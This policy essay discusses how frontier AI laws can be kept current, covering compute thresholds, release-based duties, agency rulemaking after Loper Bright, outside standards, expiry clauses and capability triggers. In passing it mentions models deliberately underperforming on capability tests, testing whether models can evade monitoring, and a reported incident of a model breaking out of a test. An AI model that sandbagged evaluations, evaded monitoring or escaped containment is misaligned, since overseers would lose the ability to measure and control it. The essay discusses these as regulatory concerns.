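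Legislators care most about what a model can do, so a law could use measured capability to decide which models it covers. It could apply, for example, to any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. But a developer can't test for this until the model exists, the results may be ambiguous, and the model might do badly on purpose. Somebody also has to keep writing harder tests.

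The shared limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed would rely partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the companies' tests used different settings.

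Kaplan would test a finished model's abilities, test whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Radar Digital reports that he also wants independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes. A regulator would learn far more from all this than from a count of operations, but it would be too expensive to do for every model.

Compute may therefore be most useful as an easy first filter. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to test them, and the results would determine their other duties. Epoch AI similarly suggests that compute could identify which models deserve scrutiny without predicting exactly what they can do. The threshold would have to be fairly low, because a dangerous model below it would not be tested. This favors a threshold of 10^25 over one of 10^26.

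An agency can list models that a compute threshold misses. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk if, for instance, its benchmark results or number of business users justify it. The director of the US National Security Agency makes similar decisions under the June executive order. Officials can update a list faster than a legislature can amend a threshold, but they can also use the list to favour one company over another, and they can't list a model that its developer has kept secret.

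### Duties that begin at release

A rule's wording can go out of date, as can its numbers. Legislators attached many duties, such as SB 53's transparency reports, to a model's release because that used to be when a model could first do much harm. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under that definition, a company that uses a model only for its own work hasn't deployed it, even if thousands of copies are running.

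Developers now have models well ahead of those they sell. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November one is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. A duty that begins at release would not yet apply to any of them.

A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. A thief could steal the weights, or the model could break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in the July incident. Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover that incident. A developer could also use the model to build a stronger successor faster than its staff can check the work. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and such improvement could happen entirely before release.

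The newer texts partly allow for this. SB 53 provides for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, a framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and catastrophic risk can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But a framework describes a procedure, so outsiders could read it without learning that a particular new model had tested badly.

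California's November recommendations would require independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. Legislators would have to decide when testing starts. There is nothing to test on the first day of training, and developers constantly try out partly trained versions, so "first internal use" could refer to almost any point in training. A more durable trigger might be the first time a model can run code or use the internet without a person approving each step. This trigger would cover a model's work inside the company as well as its public release, though rules on protecting weights from theft would have to start earlier.

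## Writing laws that can be updated

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether their models can break into a well-defended computer network. The best test in 2027 will probably be too easy by 2029. If legislators write the 2027 test into a statute, only they can replace it. They could instead let an agency or a standards body choose the test, set an expiry date for the law, attach stricter duties to abilities no model has yet, or let states write better rules. Most of these options make a rule quicker to change by giving someone other than national lawmakers more control over it.

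### Leaving the details to an agency

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decide much of what they must contain. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements, and the bill calls for a review of them at least once a year. The same deadline applies to rules on licensing independent verification organizations and on how much a developer can change a model before it has to publish a new report.

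The bill requires the usual federal procedure for making rules, called notice and comment.

| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agency gathers evidence and writes a proposal | Months or years |
| White House review | The budget office checks an important rule, once before the agency proposes it and again before the agency adopts it | Up to 90 days each time |
| Notice and comment | The agency publishes the proposal with its reasons, and anyone can object | 30 to 60 days |
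| Final rule | The agency answers the main objections, revises the text and publishes it | Several months to over a year |
| Waiting period | Companies prepare to comply | At least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Court challenge | A company asks a judge to strike the rule down | Often a year or two |

The 180-day deadline looks unrealistic. If the White House took the full 90 days for each review, the two reviews would take all 180 days. Even with 30-day reviews and a 30-day comment period, the Under Secretary would have only 90 days to hire staff, write the rules and answer objections. When the Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009, it found that agencies had taken about four years on average to finish them. An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, such as an emergency, but a judge may later reject its reason.

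A yearly review doesn't guarantee a yearly change, because each amendment has to go through the same steps. A rule that named one hacking test could be out of date before it took effect. The Under Secretary would do better to require developers to find out what a skilled attacker could achieve with the model, and to let testers choose the method.

Illinois's law gives no agency a general power to make rules. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the field has not yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report on the law each year and recommend any updates, but legislators have to pass them. If the first audits in 2028 revealed a fault in the law, the agency could describe it in January 2029, legislators could amend the law that spring, and the change might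 take effect in January 2030.

That is about two years, quicker than the average federal rule in the 2009 study, so a state legislature that wants to act can be as fast as a federal agency. Bullock makes a different case for rulemaking, based on what an agency can do with it. He argues that Illinois could not run a complicated auditing programme for out-of-state technology companies even if it had the power, whereas the Commerce Department has decades of experience with such programmes. He also notes that the department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by writing a few general sentences on each topic.

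### What the Supreme Court will accept

An agency can make only the rules that a statute allows, and American judges now read those statutes more strictly. From 1984, the doctrine of *Chevron* deference required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about the National Marine Fisheries Service's use of a 1976 statute to make fishing boats pay for the federal observers they carried. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

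At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject Congress might soon legislate on, and asked whether Congress would want courts to settle the policy questions it left open, according to FedScoop. For example, a statute might require "adequate" tests of "advanced" models, and an agency might read "advanced" to include a small model that is very good at hacking. Before 2024, a judge would probably have accepted that reading. Now she might respect the agency's experience, but she would have to choose the best reading herself.

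Congress can still let an agency decide something if the statute clearly says so. In one of the U.S. Supreme Court's examples, operators of nuclear facilities must report dangerous defects, and the statute lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define in its rules which hazards are serious enough. Congress could let an agency define a critical AI safety incident in the same way. A judge would then check only that the agency had stayed within its powers and explained its decision properly. Even a word such as "appropriate" can leave an agency some flexibility, and *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) notes that a statute may delegate a decision without saying so perfectly clearly. But a developer can sue over every unclear phrase, and the agency won't know whether its rule is valid until the case ends.

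In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to matter most in the lower courts. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but lower courts continued to do so until the decision overruled *Chevron*.

Under a separate rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization", as Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* explains. A duty to "promote safe AI" would hardly be enough to let an agency require a license for every frontier model.

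The major questions doctrine may be getting weaker. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by 6 to 3, that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't authorise tariffs, although the government had collected more than $200 billion from them. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, according to Legalytics, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the doctrine as now "more tenuous". This doesn't help an AI regulator much, because the other three justices in the majority read the statute in the ordinary way and also found that a vague phrase didn't support such a large power.

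The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) offers a template for clearer delegations. Congress would name the official, the subject of the rules and the points they must cover. It would set an 18-month deadline for the final rules and end the power after ten years unless Congress renewed it. By August 2026, no committee or drafting office in Congress had changed how it writes delegations in response to *Loper Bright*.

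The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to the template, but some of its delegations would hold up better in court than others. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", so a rule making developers fix faults that an IVO finds should be fairly safe. It also allows "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the IVO programme. That should cover a rule on how IVOs encrypt their reports, but an Under Secretary who used it to limit the size of training runs would probably lose in court.

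### Borrowing a standard

Legislators can also require or encourage companies to follow a standard that somebody else maintains. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if they follow a recognised standard, such as the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When NIST revises the framework, companies have a year to comply with the new version. NIST published a revision in February 2024, so Ohio's rule changed without a vote by the state legislature.

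When a federal agency adopts a private standard in a rule, it normally has to name a particular edition and issue a new rule to adopt a later one. This keeps private groups from changing federal law by themselves, but some federal rules still refer to standards that engineers replaced long ago.

A law that relies on outside standards can also be delayed if those standards are not ready. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk uses by April 2025. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Experts nominated by national standards bodies draft the standards, and many of them work for companies that the standards will affect. They try to reach consensus and then put the text to a vote, which can take years. They missed the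 deadline, which helped to delay most of the high-risk rules by 16 months. Because late standards could delay the rules, companies that did not want the rules had little reason to speed up the drafting.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was much quicker to write. Work began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later and about ten weeks late. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts, and the experts had to listen to objections but didn't need everybody's agreement.

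Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, and the AI Office focuses on whether it follows the code. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance another way. Signing doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The drafters held separate workshops for developers, which critics thought gave the companies too much influence over rules meant for them.

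Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose that a neutral government body such as NIST set the standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. Outside auditors would apply them, and a model would need a licence based on the audit. To protect developers from delays, an audit would count as approved if the government didn't act within a set time, as happens when American officials review mergers. But a dangerous model could then get a licence because the agency had too few staff to read its audit in time.

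### Laws with an end date

An expiry clause forces legislators to look at a law again. Congress put one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not agreed to renew it, and companies lost the protection for about six weeks until Congress temporarily restored it. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have renewed and updated the law.

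The law lapsed without a judgement that it had failed. Renewing a law takes most of the same steps as passing one. If renewal had a 90% chance of getting through each of six steps, the law would have only a 53% chance of surviving. An expiry date also helps a law's opponents, who can end it by blocking renewal instead of having to win a vote to repeal it.

When adding an expiry clause, legislators should consider which part of a law would do less harm if it lapsed by accident. If reporting duties expire, the government loses information about dangerous models, whereas if a ban on state laws expires, states can legislate again. The June draft sensibly put a three-year limit on its preemption of state law.

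A review clause is milder, because the law continues if nobody acts on the review. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions in SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators can ignore the recommendations, as they can in Illinois. A review clause would have more force if the legislature had to vote on the recommendations within, say, 90 days.

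### Duties that wait for a capability

Legislators can also pass a requirement now that takes effect only when a model gains a specified ability. For example, a law could require a developer to move its model weights to a much more secure facility once the model can break into a well-defended network without help. Developers wouldn't have to pay for the extra security early, and legislators wouldn't have to pass a new law after the danger appeared.

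The FRONTIER Act contains a limited version of this for very large developers. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" show that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to send a new report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has seven days to explain what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must have both responses within 21 days after the developer receives the report. The process takes at most four weeks, far less time than writing a rule.

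A duty triggered by a new ability takes effect quickly only if somebody notices the ability. Test results are often ambiguous, and the developer may prefer the reading that costs it less. A legislature could reduce this problem by making the duty begin when the developer can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic took this approach voluntarily in May 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The drawback is that such a duty would also cover some harmless models.

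If a secure facility takes a year to build, a law that requires one only once a model can carry out an attack comes a year too late. The requirement should start at an earlier sign, such as a model completing half the steps of the attack. Legislators also have to name in advance the abilities that trigger such requirements. A list written in 2026 would surely include biological weapons and hacking, but it might omit the ability that turns out to matter most in 2030.

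### States first, with a federal minimum

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws within ten months of one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. Illinois kept the main definitions and added audits, so a later legislature could improve on an earlier one's work without starting again.

Congress could build on this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, but about 30 states now require more. A federal minimum for AI might require every large developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while a state could require the report within 24 hours or in more detail. If Congress then neglected the law for ten years, the states could keep updating theirs.

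The main drawback is that a developer might have to send several states different reports about the same incident. Illinois partly addresses this by letting its emergency management agency publish a list of federal laws, regulations or guidance with reporting and audit requirements at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow those instead. If it doesn't follow them after declaring that it will, it has broken Illinois law, so even federal guidance with no penalty of its own could become enforceable there.

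States also have less expertise than the federal government, and a law that California writes for its own companies affects people who can't vote in California. Beier and MacCarthy would give the federal government sole control over biological and cyber risks, but let states keep their consumer protection, privacy and injury laws.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the main safety duties, which are catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. It's unclear whether "new" would leave existing state laws in force. The June draft set an end date for its section on state laws, but the July text does not. If the federal rules went out of date, states could not add stronger ones until Congress changed the law.

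### Who gets to change the rule

Each design gives a different group the power to change the rule or let it lapse.

| Design | Who controls changes | How quickly the rule can change |
|---|---|---|
| Precise statute | Legislators | About a year in a willing state, often much longer in Congress |
| Agency rule | Officials who answer to the president or a governor | Six months at best; about four years on average in the 2009 study |
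| Outside standard | Technical experts, many from industry | Nine months for the EU's code; over two years for its harmonised standards |
| Expiry clause | Anyone who can block a renewal | On a fixed date |
| Capability trigger | Whoever tests the model | Days or weeks |
| States above a federal minimum | State legislators | About a year |

One argument for precise statutes is that they are predictable. Developers plan data centres and training runs years ahead, and they can prepare more easily for a duty to report within 72 hours than for whatever an agency may decide next year. A court can also fairly impose a larger fine on a company that knew exactly what it had to do.

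Precise statutes are also more democratic. The question of how much danger people should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software is only partly technical. When Congress decides it, members vote in public and can lose their seats, whereas standards committees are unelected.

A precise statute is also harder for a hostile administration to undo. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and let the president remove members of independent agencies at will, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported, so Congress can no longer protect an AI regulator by giving it a bipartisan board with fixed terms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety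 concerns. An unwilling Under Secretary could write weak framework rules or license no IVOs, but couldn't lengthen the Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

The administration could still decline to enforce that deadline. The bill guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. But a later federal suit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, so a hostile administration could delay the state by bringing a weak case and pursuing it slowly.

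But legislators can also write a precise rule that is wrong. California's definition of a critical safety incident left out the Hugging Face breach because nobody was hurt. An agency with the power to change the definition could have proposed a correction within months, without waiting for a majority of legislators. It could also have asked engineers what else the definition missed. The Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* argues that AI changes too quickly for Congress to pass a new law each time, so Congress should expressly give a technically skilled regulator the power to adjust the rules.

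Bullock thinks a law that delegates authority may be worth having even if a hostile administration uses it badly, because its powers would still be available when a serious incident or a new president changed the politics. Without the law, even a willing president would have to wait for Congress or stretch an old statute, as the administration did with Fable 5.

Legislators can keep some control over the powers they delegate. In the EU, the Commission can amend certain parts of the AI Act, including its computing threshold, but either the Parliament or the national governments can block a change within three months. The power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless either of them objects. In 1983, the US Supreme Court barred a similar veto by one chamber of Congress. Congress can still cancel a federal rule, but both chambers have to vote to do so and the president normally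 has to sign. In Maine, agencies submit their most important rules to the legislature before adopting them, so legislators can reject a rule before any company has to follow it.

A statute can also contain a default that applies if the agency does nothing. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste before companies buried it. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies could not bury untreated waste of any kind that still had no standard. Companies that might have welcomed a delay now needed the rules, and the agency finished the last of them on the day of the deadline. Congress could write a similar default for frontier AI. For example, if the Under Secretary had licensed no IVO after two years, the statute could require very large developers to give the government's own testers the access that an IVO would have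 had.
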